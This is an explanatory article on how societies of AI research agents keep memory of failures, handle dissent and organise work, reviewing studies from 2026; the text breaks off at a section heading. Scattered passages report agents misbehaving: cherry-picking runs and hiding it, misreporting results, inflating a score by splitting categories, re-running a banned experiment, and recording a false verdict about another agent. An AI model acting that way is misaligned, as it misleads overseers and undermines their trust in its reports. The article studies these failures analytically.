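# Institutional memory, dissent and governance in long-running societies of AI research agents

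## What a long-running society of research agents is

A long-running society of research agents is a population of AI programs that do research together, share computing power and work under common rules. Some programs last only hours, but the population, its rules and its records can last for months. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe how developers are arriving at this arrangement. Earlier research systems built on language models each carried a single project from question to paper. As agents get cheaper, it becomes practical to run thousands of them at once, on many questions, with a shared budget. Such a population has problems that are familiar in laboratories and companies. Newcomers have to find out what their predecessors learned, someone has to decide which work gets resources, and a lone dissenter may be right.

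### Agents and what they can keep in view

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or starting an experiment; the program carries it out and returns the result; the model then proposes the next action. Everything the model considers at each step must fit in its context window, whose size is measured in tokens (a token is usually a bit shorter than a word). *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists windows of 200,000 tokens for earlier models and one million for two that were current in March 2026. A long project exceeds both limits. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, doubts that a 24-hour run will fit in any currently planned window. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills, so problems start before it is full.

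The model also learns nothing lasting from the text in its context window. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică et al., 2025) contrasts language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, which held facts and rules in an explicit knowledge base. A user could tell such a system a new fact and it would keep it. A language model can use a new fact from a prompt for that session, but the next session starts without it. Developers have to retrain the model to change the model itself.

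Developers work around these limits in two main ways. With stored memory, the agent writes notes to files outside the model and reads them back later. With compaction, the system replaces the agent's history with a shorter summary, from which the agent continues. Isabella He calls compaction "lossy by design", since somebody or something has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter.

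### One project, several agents

In a small demonstration in the same guide, Isabella He set an agent to compare eight synthetic review articles, totalling about 329,000 tokens, on organisms used to study ageing. After the agent had read all eight, compaction replaced its history with a summary of about 2,800 tokens. A search of the summary for six details found all three that were central to the task, such as the name of the shortest-lived vertebrate in the laboratory, but none of the three from appendix tables. The agent then wrote its comparison without reopening any of the articles. This was a single run with details picked to make the point, so it illustrates the mechanism but cannot be used to estimate the rate of loss.

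Suppose the project continues for some weeks, with a fresh agent every day. One of the lost table entries measured how far the trials of certain food supplements disagreed. The first agent saw that figure and reasoned that the reported benefit was shaky, but wrote in its summary only that the supplements lengthen life. The second agent takes this as given and designs an experiment around it. It uses a low dose to save money, finds no effect, and writes "supplements tested, no effect" in its summary. A third agent, looking for something to work on, crosses supplements off the list. It has no way to learn that the dose was low, or that there had been a reason to expect mixed results. A fourth, given a summary that does not mention supplements, repeats the second agent's experiment.

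The articles are still on disk, so any of these agents could look up the missing figure if it had some sign that the figure existed. The first agent's reasoning is harder to recover, because it existed only in the history that compaction removed. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

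The AI Village is a public experiment, run by the research initiative AI Digest, in which agents built on models from several companies work on common goals. After 40 actions an agent must decide what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long the agent condenses it. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that conclusions survive this process while the reasoning and doubts around them often drop out. An entry such as "I checked the document thoroughly" stays in the file long after the details of the check are gone. These are field observations without counts, but they fit what one would expect from the way the memory works. Summaries can drop standing rules as well as findings.

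### Four ways to organise many agents

Asaria and colleagues distinguish four forms of organisation, which differ mainly in who decides what an agent does next and in what remains when a project ends.

A pipeline fixes the sequence of stages in advance. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system close to this form. An agent called the Composer drafts a text, the Corroborator checks it against the sources, and the Critic judges its argument without seeing the sources. A draft that fails goes back for another round. Each agent's task follows from its place in the sequence. This works well once somebody has chosen the question, but a pipeline ends with its project and cannot choose the next one.

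A planner is an agent that decides what all the others do. In Google's AI co-scientist, a supervisor agent has this job. Asaria and colleagues object that a planner must know in advance which questions will be productive, and that in research this knowledge is spread among many researchers, if anyone has it at all. The argument goes back to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on the use of knowledge in society. It is weaker when the problem is well defined and a good planner can foresee most of the steps to the answer.

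The agents in a swarm share an environment but have no institutions. The AI Village is fairly close to a swarm. Its organisers set most of the goals, but otherwise they gave the agents a group chat, email, shared documents and a computer each, and watched what they did. Swarms tend to duplicate work. Asaria and colleagues cite a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. A swarm may also develop institutions. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security evaluations set up task assigners, mailboxes and veto conventions that no designer had planned.

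A society has persistent agents and explicit institutions for roles, resources, review, reputation and shared memory. The example is Research City, Asaria and colleagues' own deployment, where agents compete for grants of computing power. One form of organization can run inside another. Each funded project in Research City, for instance, runs as a pipeline of about a hundred agents. The claim that a society does better than a planner or a swarm at large scale rests only on argument so far, because nobody has yet compared the three at that scale on equal computing budgets.

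Current deployments vary widely in size. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. A little over a year later, according to Kozobarich, it had 27 working eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. About ten thousand agents have done research in Research City, but the lasting members, which propose projects and build up a reputation, number a few hundred. They have been through only a few funding rounds.

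### Institutions and institutional memory

An institution is a standing rule or procedure, such as peer review or a grant cycle, that shapes what agents can do and what they gain from doing it. An instruction, by contrast, only tells an agent what it should do. For example, the Critic in Waites's system has to judge the argument without consulting the sources. A designer could instruct it not to open them, but Waites gives it no means of doing so. Human organisations can rarely make it impossible to break a rule. A journal can ask its reviewers not to find out who wrote a paper, but it has to trust them to comply.

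Waites takes the reasoning from organisation theory. James March and Herbert Simon argued in 1958 that people have limited attention, memory and capacity to calculate, and that organisations respond by splitting large problems into parts that one person can handle. Waites treats the context window as the same kind of limit. The comparison is useful, but it understates the difference in memory, because an employee still remembers most of the job after a weekend away.

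Institutional memory means stored records that outlast individual agents and shape what later ones do, so an archive that no agent opens does not count. The idea comes from the study of human organisations. *Understanding Organizational Memory* repeats the common judgement that a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave it its first integrated framework. As Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* summarises the article, members of an organisation form a shared interpretation of how their decisions turned out, which can survive after those members leave. The organisation stores what prompted a decision and what the response was, and this information affects later decisions when somebody retrieves it.

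Walsh and Ungson named five places where an organisation keeps its memory: its individual members, its culture, its working procedures, its structure of roles and the physical layout of the workplace. In a society of agents, the individual members hold almost none of it. Even an agent with a lasting identity gets that identity from files that each new session reads at the start.

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) had earlier emphasised routines, meaning rules, procedures, conventions and technologies, together with the beliefs that support them. In this account, an organisation learns by turning inferences from its history into routines that guide behaviour. A routine outlasts the people who follow it and gives new members the lesson without the history. This saves a great deal of time, but a new member cannot tell from the routine alone whether the reason for it still holds.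 The third agent in the supplement project is in this position.

Levitt and March also point out that much is never recorded, because recording costs too much or because somebody declares a case an exception that sets no precedent. The memory can also be inconsistent, since subgroups keep deviant memories of what happened, and these gain influence when the fortunes of the dominant coalition change. Agents do not keep such memories by default, because an objection that no agent writes down is usually lost when the session ends.

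The proposal to organise artificial problem solvers like scientists is much older than language models. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that scientific research succeeds because of concurrency (many people work at the same time) and pluralism (they hold competing views). They developed a variant of a programming language, Ether, to imitate some of this. Ether allowed three basic kinds of participation: proposing, supporting and opposing. Disagreement was therefore part of the design from the start. Hewitt later added other properties of science to the model. Scientists cannot unpublish a result, though they can publish a later one that contradicts it; they keep track of where information came from; and they put effort into testing it. Designers today have the same requirements when they ask for provenance (the trail behind a record) and supersession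 (replacing a record with a corrected one while keeping the old version readable).

### Why memory, dissent and coordination depend on one another

A shared record spreads errors as readily as lessons. An agent that finds a gap in its memory may fill it with an invented detail. Other agents in the group can then pick up the detail, document it and build decisions on it, as Kozobarich describes. Several documents then agree because they all repeat the same mistake. Levitt and March saw a similar problem among human organisations that pool their experience. If the experiences are not independent, the organisations overestimate how much evidence they have, and some of what each hears from the others is its own earlier view repeated.

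Sharing results can also end an inquiry too soon. Asaria and colleagues draw on earlier models of research communities, in which groups that share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer. Suppose method A succeeds half the time and method B 60% of the time. After five trials of each, A will be ahead about one time in four, perhaps with three successes to B's two. If every lab reads this at once and switches to A, A's observed success rate settles near its true 50%, while B's stays at 40% because no lab runs B any more. The society has then chosen the worse method even though every entry in its record is correct, so better storage would not help. It needs a lab that keeps working on B against the common view, and a way of dividing the budget that funds that work.

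Holding results back for a while gives such a lab more time but leads to repeated work. Research City therefore has its agents present results at periodic conferences. Asaria and colleagues leave open how often agents should communicate to stay informed without losing their diversity.

Agreement also affects what goes into the record. During a game in the AI Village, in which some agents secretly played saboteurs, the group voted out an agent that had had a technical failure. The next day an administrator told them the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. According to Kozobarich, one of them wrote in its memory that the excluded agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any later session that starts from that entry gets the group's verdict without the correction.

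## How a failed attempt becomes a record others can use

In the supplement project, the second agent left the note "supplements tested, no effect", which was accurate but of little use to anyone else. A later agent needed to know that the dose was low, that the result did not show whether higher doses work, and that a higher dose was the obvious next test. A failure record has separate places for what the agent tried, how it failed, how far the failure generalises and what to try instead.

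*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) sets out a full procedure for producing records of failed attempts and tests it on a small scale.

### From attempt to record

The procedure uses a research agent, a second agent called the curator, and a shared bank of records. After the research agent makes an attempt, its code, output, error messages and any notes on its reasoning stay on disk in their final state. The curator reads these files and writes one record of the attempt. Before the next attempt, a research agent reads the bank and marks each record as adopted or rejected, giving a reason that refers to the particular failure. It then makes its own attempt, which the curator also records. Wang calls this a negative-knowledge layer because a developer can add it to an existing system of research agents without redesigning the rest.

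Each record includes free text describing the route the agent took and what happened. The curator must classify the attempt by choosing from fixed lists. The last column of this table shows how a curator might classify the low-dose supplement trial.

| Field | What the curator decides | Allowed values | Supplement trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where the failure arose | Implementation, communication or method; for the equation study below, also hypothesis or measurement | Method: the dose was too low for a fair test |
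| Scope | How far it generalises | Local, bound to one regime, or general | Bound to one regime: low doses |
| Degree | What the evidence amounts to | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, caused by an artefact, or overclaimed | Inconclusive |
| Action | What a later agent should do | Retry, change method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route | Change method |
| Risk | How the failure could mislead later work | Low (an omission), medium (drift) or high (false progress) | High: others may treat the question as settled |

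Two more text fields record why the attempt failed and what to try instead. Wang includes them so that the bank does not turn into a list of prohibitions.

Because the curator picks labels from fixed lists, it has to choose between "contradicted" and "inconclusive". In free prose it could write that a trial "did not show a clear effect", which fits both a refuted claim and a test too weak to tell. The label can still be wrong, and readers can detect a wrong one only by going back to the files.

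Records are also short, so that an agent can read the whole bank at once. A record of a single failure in Wang's first experiment took about 300 tokens. A few dozen records of that length fit in a context window, but 10,000 would need about three million tokens, more than the largest windows mentioned earlier. The rule that an agent must judge every record therefore suits a project with a few agents. A large society would have to select records first, so an agent could not adopt or reject the ones left out.

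The adopt-or-reject rule exists because an agent can ignore a lesson it has been shown. In one of Wang's experiments, the agent had to list in each plan the records it relied on and the records it rejected, with a sentence explaining how they shaped the plan. A person can compare that sentence with what the agent then did. People can also revise records at any point, but nobody has to approve a record before it enters the bank.

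### Why the agent that failed does not write the record

An agent that has spent hours on an approach has a history full of reasons why the approach nearly worked, so Wang expects its account to tend towards describing the failure as a near miss. Wang therefore gives the task of writing the account to a curator that sees only the files.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents' accounts of their own work need checking against the files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by research agents. About four in five of the claims without proper support used a number that was in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A curator who worked from such a paper would copy the mistake into the bank, while one who worked from the output files could at least find out which run produced the number.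 The study covered finished papers, though, and a curator may mix up runs too.

None of Wang's experiments compared the curator's records with records written by the agent that failed, so the case for using a separate curator relies on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. A separate curator also cannot recover an agent's good reason for trying something if the agent never wrote it down.

### Three timeouts and a change of method

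Wang's clearest example comes from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 programming tasks taken from published scientific work. Task 072 asks for a program that maps one person's EEG signals (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) onto another's. The data consist of 16,540 samples, each with 17 channels of 200 values.

The first attempt trained a U-Net, a kind of neural network, for about 7,800 steps on an ordinary processor and hit the time limit. The second attempt, which had the first one's code and error output to work from, used larger batches and cut the training to about 260 steps, but it also timed out. The third used a smaller network and also timed out. Each change was a sensible response to the timeout, but rested on the assumption that the task needed a neural network.

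The curator then read the files from all three failed attempts. When a task has failed several times, its record has extra fields for a summary of the rounds, the routes they rule out and a shared diagnosis. The curator treated the three networks as one failed route and diagnosed the problem as computation too heavy for the processor. It recommended fitting a separate linear regression to each channel, which needs no lengthy training because the best fit can be calculated directly. A fresh agent that saw only this record followed the recommendation, using least squares, and passed.

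It is hard to say how much of this is due to the diagnosis. The fourth agent received the record and, unlike the second and third, did not see any earlier code. Agents tend to modify the code they are given, so part of the benefit may have come from leaving it out. But the first agent also started without code and chose a neural network, which suggests that leaving out the code would not have been enough on its own.

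### The retry test

Wang ran the same comparison on the 38 ScienceAgentBench tasks that a program can mark without human judgement, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. Each task's instructions and data were the same in every condition, and only the block of the prompt reserved for memory changed.

| Condition | Memory shown to the later attempt | Tasks passed (of 38) | Size of that memory | Median tokens per task, all steps |
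|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | None | 12 (31.6%) | – | – |
| Plain retry | None | 12 (31.6%) | – | – |
| One record | Record of one failure | 14 (36.8%) | 296 tokens | About 53,000 |
| Self-debugging, up to three rounds | Earlier code and error output | 17 (44.7%) | 1,109 tokens | About 56,000 |
| Distilled record | One record of three failures | 18 (47.4%) | 795 tokens | About 101,000 |

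The plain retry is a useful comparison because language models give different answers on different runs, so some tasks might pass the second time by luck. It brought no gain here, while a retry with one record passed two more of the 38 tasks. That difference is small and could be due to chance.

Self-debugging and the distilled record differ by a single task. The distilled condition also had the advantage of a fourth attempt after the same three failed rounds. Wang emphasises that the records are smaller than the raw feedback, which is true of the text handed to the next agent, but the whole process used more tokens. The curator needed about 27,000 tokens to read three failures and write them up, and the extra attempt brought the total to 101,000 tokens a task, against 56,000 for self-debugging. The additional 45,000 tokens would have been enough for roughly two more rounds of self-debugging.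 Without a condition that uses the tokens that way, the test cannot show that distilling failures is the better use of them.

Wang points out that a record can still be worth the tokens it uses if several agents read it. A round of self-debugging uses a little under 20,000 tokens, so a 27,000-token record saves tokens overall once it has spared later agents two failed rounds. In the retry test, each record had exactly one reader, working on the same task. In a society with hundreds of agents, each record could have many more readers, but the saving depends on how many of them would otherwise have made the same mistake, so a record of an unusual failure may never save any tokens.

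### Using records on new problems

Wang's other experiments tested whether records from one task help with different tasks. The agents had to simulate a pair of coupled equations first studied in 2025. One equation describes a current, which can form a bore (a steep moving front), and the other describes waves, which can form solitons (single humps that keep their shape as they travel). The agents could not look up a standard way to compute the combined system because none exists.

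In the first stage, agents ran stress tests on the coupled equations and on simpler relatives. The tests produced a bank of 58 records, 43 of failures and 15 of successes. In the second stage, agents took on three new questions: whether a soliton survives a slight disturbance, whether a smooth wave packet breaks up into a train of solitons, and what happens when a bore runs into a soliton. They had up to three rounds per question, and a program checked that the simulation stayed stable and showed the expected kind of behaviour. All these agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

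Agents without a bank of records from earlier attempts solved none of the three tasks. Agents with only the records of successes solved one, while those with only the records of failures solved all three, as did those with the full bank. Wang argues that this is because a method that works on one equation often fails on a related one, and agents can learn from the records of failures where it fails. In the wave-packet task, for example, agents with only the records of successes reused a method that had worked on a simpler equation, and it failed on the coupled pair.

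The result is striking, but it rests on only three tasks, with one reported outcome for each task and condition. The bank of failures was also almost three times the size of the bank of successes, which may partly explain its advantage. The two kinds of record also overlap. In the bore task, the agent with only failure records succeeded in its second round by adding a damping term, whose strength it took from a "failure" record. That record described how the usual method broke down on bores and then gave a setting that worked. According to the agent's own note, that setting had succeeded on exactly the same starting conditions, so the bank already contained most of the answer for this task.

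The record is still useful. If a note covers only what went wrong, the next agent has to find a replacement, and Wang remarks that without the working value the agent would have had no idea how much damping to use. But the experiment is better evidence for recording the fix along with the failure than for the idea that agents learn more from failures than from successes.

For the transfer test, Wang used a different pair of equations, in which the current behaves much as before but the waves follow a different law. Agents now running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted four tasks. Those without a bank solved none, those with 30 records from the earlier equations solved two, and those with 21 records made for the new equations solved three. Agents given both sets of records also solved three.

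The total does not show how results differed between tasks. Agents with only the old records solved the fourth task, while agents with the new records, alone or with the old ones, failed it. On another task, the old records led an agent to a method that suits the earlier equations but makes the new ones unstable. This did not lower the score, because agents without records failed that task too. With four tasks, it is reasonable to conclude that some numerical lessons carry over and some mislead, but not to estimate how often either happens.

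### Handing over the reasons for a failure

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a system that designs computer algorithms by running agents one after another on the same problem. When an agent finishes, it puts its code, logs and scores in an Archive and adds a short entry to a Research Digest saying what it tried, what it learned, what did not work and what it would do next. Agents make these records themselves, without a curator. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the Digest and looks up details in the Archive when it needs them.

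One run shows why a score alone is a poor record of a failure. The problem was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. An early agent based its solution on a standard method for connecting points in a network, at a cost of $772. The next agent reformulated the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver searches for the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices, and the cost rose to $1,104. A follow-up attempt failed, and its agent reported seeing no opportunities. The agent after that kept the formulation, reduced the number of connections the solver had to consider, and cut the cost to $644.

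A search that keeps only the best-scoring programs would have dropped the new formulation when it scored $1,104. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, an account of the project by one of its developers, attributes the recovery to the Digest, which preserved both the bad score and the reason for trying the formulation. The run also shows how much can depend on the "action" field in a scheme like Wang's, because a curator could reasonably have chosen "abandon the route" after two failures in a row.

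Karimi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to test what each contributed. A single agent working alone reached an average cost of $902, or $765 when the system summarised its older history to free up space. A sequence of fresh agents that passed on only their best code reached $700, and the complete system reached $662. The published human solution costs $626. Most of the improvement over the single agent therefore came from managing the context window and starting afresh, and the written knowledge accounts for the last $38. Removing the Digest worsened results more than removing the Archive, though both effects were modest. This comparison is more informative than most evidence on failure records because the versions attempted the same problem and differed in what they passed on. But it covers only one problem, and the Digest contains successes as well as failures.

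### Counting failures and sending lessons to the right role

Some failures need much less explanation. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents search the web together to fill in tables of facts. For each failure, the system's Failure Memory stores the type, a signature that identifies it within the task, advice on what to do instead, how many times it has occurred and when it last did. Typical entries are a query that returned nothing useful or a website that refused access. When an agent runs into a failure already on the list, the system raises the count and strengthens the advice not to retry.

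Counting failures works well for a site that blocks automated visitors, since ten refusals are better evidence than one, but it would be risky for experiments. If five agents each test a supplement at the same low dose, the count reaches five, but the society still has no evidence about higher doses. Repeated failures are stronger evidence against an idea only if the attempts differed in ways that could have mattered. SearchOS did better than the systems it was compared with on two search benchmarks. The published comparisons vary its scheduling, table design and library of search skills, but none removes the Failure Memory alone, so they don't show how much it contributed.

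Mathematics is at the other extreme, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which agents translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The agents keep files on the proof approaches they have tried and the statements that turned out to be false. The agent in charge can attach selected files when it assigns a task. For example, an agent that is cheap to run first searches the existing library of proofs, and its memo goes to the agent that writes the new proof, which then doesn't have to repeat the search.

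The Sibyl system goes further and selects lessons according to each agent's job. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, noticed in early runs that agents would write down the right lesson and then repeat the mistake, because the lesson never reached the agent that planned the next experiment. (This is a different Wang from the one cited for the negative-knowledge layer.) Sibyl now sorts lessons by type and adds them to the instructions of the relevant agents. Lessons about experiments go to the agents that plan and run them, those about analysis to the supervisor and critics, and those about writing to the drafters and editors. The system's memory holds 416 recurring problems, including 212 with experiments, 89 with writing and 84 with analysis.

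A pilot experiment on caching, a method for speeding up a language model, ran for 54 minutes before it revealed a 15.2× overhead. According to Sibyl's review, a ten-minute speed check would have revealed this. The lesson is to run the speed check first, so it should go to whoever schedules experiments, since an agent studying that caching method would gain little from it.

To find out whether lessons have any effect, the Sibyl team looked for cases where the files connect an early signal to a later change in what the agents did. The team identified eight clear cases by hand, typically with one round of work between the signal and the change. This is a stricter test than counting stored lessons, and other systems could adopt it. But the team was auditing its own system after the fact. It did not estimate how many useful lessons led to no change, and it does not claim that Sibyl outperforms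 other systems.

### What it would save to know about earlier failures

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 runs by AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Better records could save at most that share, and probably far less, because many failures are new and some are a necessary step towards a solution.

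One proposal would replace the research paper with a package of files, one of which records the whole course of the work as a tree. Each dead end in the tree is recorded with its hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. Nobody has to write this record by hand, because at the end of each session a program extracts decisions and failures from the conversation between researcher and agent and notes whether each came from the human or the AI.

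On five RE-Bench tasks, Liu and colleagues compared agents that had such a package, including records of failures from earlier runs, with agents that had a conventional write-up and the same code. The agents with the failure records made a useful first move earlier on all five. On one task, the agent with the records adopted a productive approach after nine minutes, while the agent without them noticed the same idea after six and a half hours. On another, the agent without the records tried a method at 19 minutes, saw it fail, and tried it again at 350 minutes, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. But on two of the tasks the agent without the records finished ahead, partly because the other stayed too close to what earlier runs had tried.

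### Why failures go unreported, and whether agents differ

Human scientists have known for decades that failed experiments tend to go unpublished. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports on a study that tracked what became of a set of social-science experiments. Those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Much of the loss therefore happens before journals are involved, when researchers decide that a null result is not worth writing up.

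Not writing up a failed attempt is often the right decision for the individual. Writing takes time that could go into work more likely to succeed, and a null result is hard to interpret, since the effect may be absent or the experiment may have been poor. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who avoid wasted effort and may never know it.

Some of this is easier with agents. An agent can write up a failure in minutes, and most of the raw material is already on disk. Wang adds that an agent does not need credit for publications, so a designer can assign one to keep records of failures. The difficulty then lies in designing rewards. Rewarding an agent equally for successes and well-documented failures weakens its incentive to make progress, but rewarding only successes may lead it to report progress it hasn't made. Wang proposes splitting the work between a research agent that pursues results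 and a curator that keeps the records and has no stake in the results.

It is unclear whether agents are more candid than people about their failures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the opposite in two case studies, where agents started out with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, even though seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected cherry-picking. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, caught the error each time. With so few cases, it is safest to assume that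 candour depends on the task, the instructions and what counts as success.

Agents also learn from what humans chose to publish. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology the rough figures are 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. An agent that relies on this literature will be too optimistic about new ideas and may propose some that have already failed. Chauhan also suggests that AI research systems could amplify the bias by a factor of about 2.2, but this figure is the product of three assumed values (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) for retrieval, writing and evaluation, not a measurement of a working system.

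### Paying for negative results

A designer can tell the agents within a single project to share their failures, but separate companies or laboratories need a reason to share theirs with each other. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that the need for this sharing will become more pressing, because agents built on similar models are likely to have similar ideas and so reach the same dead ends. They propose a market in which institutions get paid for negative results.

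A market for negative results faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. The problem is acute for negative results because the valuable part may be a single sentence, such as "this molecule failed as a catalyst", and a laboratory that advertises the result in those words gives away most of its value.

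One of their proposals avoids this by revealing only that somebody has done an experiment. Each institution would describe its experiments in a standard vocabulary and publish a hash of each description, a code from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original. An agent planning an experiment would compute the hash of its own plan and look for a match. If it found one, it could pay to see the result. The scheme depends on both sides describing the same experiment in the same way, which is difficult when laboratories use different units and instruments. Because it finds only exact matches, it would also miss similar experiments, such as a trial of the same supplement at a slightly different dose.

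If failed results earned fees, institutions could run many pointless experiments to collect them. They could also register false failures to steer competitors away from a promising idea. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that sellers put down a deposit, which they would lose if an audit found the result to be fake or worthless. They acknowledge that this favours rich institutions, which can afford to have money tied up. Nobody has tried the scheme yet.

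A society with a single operator can do without most of these mechanisms, but it may still face the underlying conflict. Agents in Research City compete for grants, so an agent that has found a dead end at its own expense gains nothing by warning its rivals unless the grant rules give it credit for the warning.

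## Why recorded lessons are ignored or do harm

During a twelve-week project at Amazon, a research agent trained a model for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and the model overfitted, learning its examples too closely to do well on new ones. The agent's instruction file included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test." The agent still re-tested 100 epochs at least six times over several runs, reasoning that the context was now different, and the training failed every time.

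### The Amazon deployment

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the two systems that ran during those twelve weeks, both for book recommendations. Both systems follow AutoResearch, a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training program, runs it and keeps the edit if a test score improves. Karpathy's experiments took five minutes each. Amazon's System A learned to place books bought by the same customers close together, and its experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. System B sorted books into nested categories, and its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one processor. Each System A experiment cost about 760 times as much as a System B experiment. Over more than 220 experiments, the team saw five recurring problems.

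| Problem | What happens | System A (60+ experiments) | System B (150+ experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility | Crashes, timeouts and garbled messages use up experiments | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst run |
| Memory decay | The agent repeats a recorded failure | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Stagnation | The agent keeps making small changes in an exhausted direction | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
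| Cost asymmetry | The agent ignores what an experiment costs | No count | 10 experiments wasted |
| Metric fixation | The agent pursues its score without asking whether it is the right one | Not applicable | None of 15 runs met all three criteria |

The rows use different units, so the table cannot show which problem caused the greatest loss. Metric fixation appeared only in System B because System A had a single score to improve. System B's agent found that it could raise its main score by repeatedly splitting the categories, until the deepest ones held one book each.

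The team groups its remedies as prevent, persist and redirect. For prevention, System A has an agent called the Code Fixer, which reads each training program before it runs and rewrites any faulty parts. An earlier version had a reviewer that only described the faults, and the research agent reintroduced the same forbidden file operation six times in four attempts. On its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours. System B's experiments use so few resources that it instead undoes changes after they fail.

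The team moved the instruction file to storage that each new job inherits, so that lessons would persist. In System B, a person kept the file up to date between runs. The repeated tests of 100 epochs still happened, and Chandran and colleagues conclude that the file made such repeats less frequent but did not end them.

In System A, an agent called the Criticizer redirects the research agent only when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments. It writes two to five sentences suggesting a different kind of solution, and the system deletes this advice after the next success. The Criticizer reacted to noise when the window was three experiments and intervened too late when it was eight. It helped most when the research agent was stuck on ways to combine the same compressed data. The Criticizer wrote that the problem lay in the input and suggested describing each book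 by its neighbours in the purchase data. The share of test cases in which a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

That share had been 3.79% for a system tuned by hand. A research agent working alone reached 4.17%, adding the Code Fixer raised it to 5.48%, and adding the Criticizer eventually raised it to 6.90%. But this is a before-and-after comparison in which later stages inherited the discoveries of earlier ones. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that the accumulated experiments may explain part of the gain, although they point out that the lone agent stalled however long it ran. The 6.90% is also the best result from 11 evaluation dates, which averaged 6.18%. No stage ran without the inherited file, so the comparison cannot show how much the stored lessons contributed.

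### Lessons that never reach the agent

Some lessons are in storage but not in the context window when the agent needs them. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, a system learned that a woman called Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her home town. When a user asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer note about "certain visits to places" and answered "maybe", although the store held enough information to answer no. In the supplement project, a search might return the note that the trial found no effect but miss the record that the dose was low.

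Compaction can have a similar effect on instructions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports case studies in which agents could not use explicit instructions effectively after compaction. Better search helps in such cases, and so does sending lessons to the right role, as Sibyl does. Neither would probably have helped with the 100 epochs, because the agent claimed that the context had changed, which suggests that it had read the ban.

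### Lessons the agent reads and does not follow

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use their memories by tampering with them. They tested four memory systems in nine environments, including web tasks, household tasks and mathematics. Some memories were full records of earlier successful runs, and others were short lessons distilled from such runs. Performance usually fell sharply when the researchers emptied the full records or swapped in irrelevant ones, but it usually changed little when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

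One of the systems stores only lessons, so its agents had no full records to rely on. Removing the lessons made the agents less successful, but replacing the text with symbols had little effect. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text in the prompt, regardless of its content. This is a reason for caution about many memory experiments, including Wang's retry test of negative-knowledge records, which compared a record with no record but not with a scrambled one.

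Zhao and colleagues trace the neglect to three causes. Many lessons are too vague to act on, models give more weight to the immediate context than to retrieved text, and on some tasks the model's general knowledge is already enough. Larger models performed better overall but made no more use of the lessons.

An agent may also apply only part of a lesson. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) analyses 400 failed attempts at tasks with household objects, in which the agent could see its entire history. In three of the four task families, the most common error was to act against earlier evidence, for example by going to an object's old location. In the fourth, which concerned earlier failed interactions, most errors came from poor reasoning about the history. Agents could avoid the action that had failed but still not work out what to do instead. This supports Wang's decision to put advice about what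 to do instead in its own field.

### Lessons that name the wrong cause

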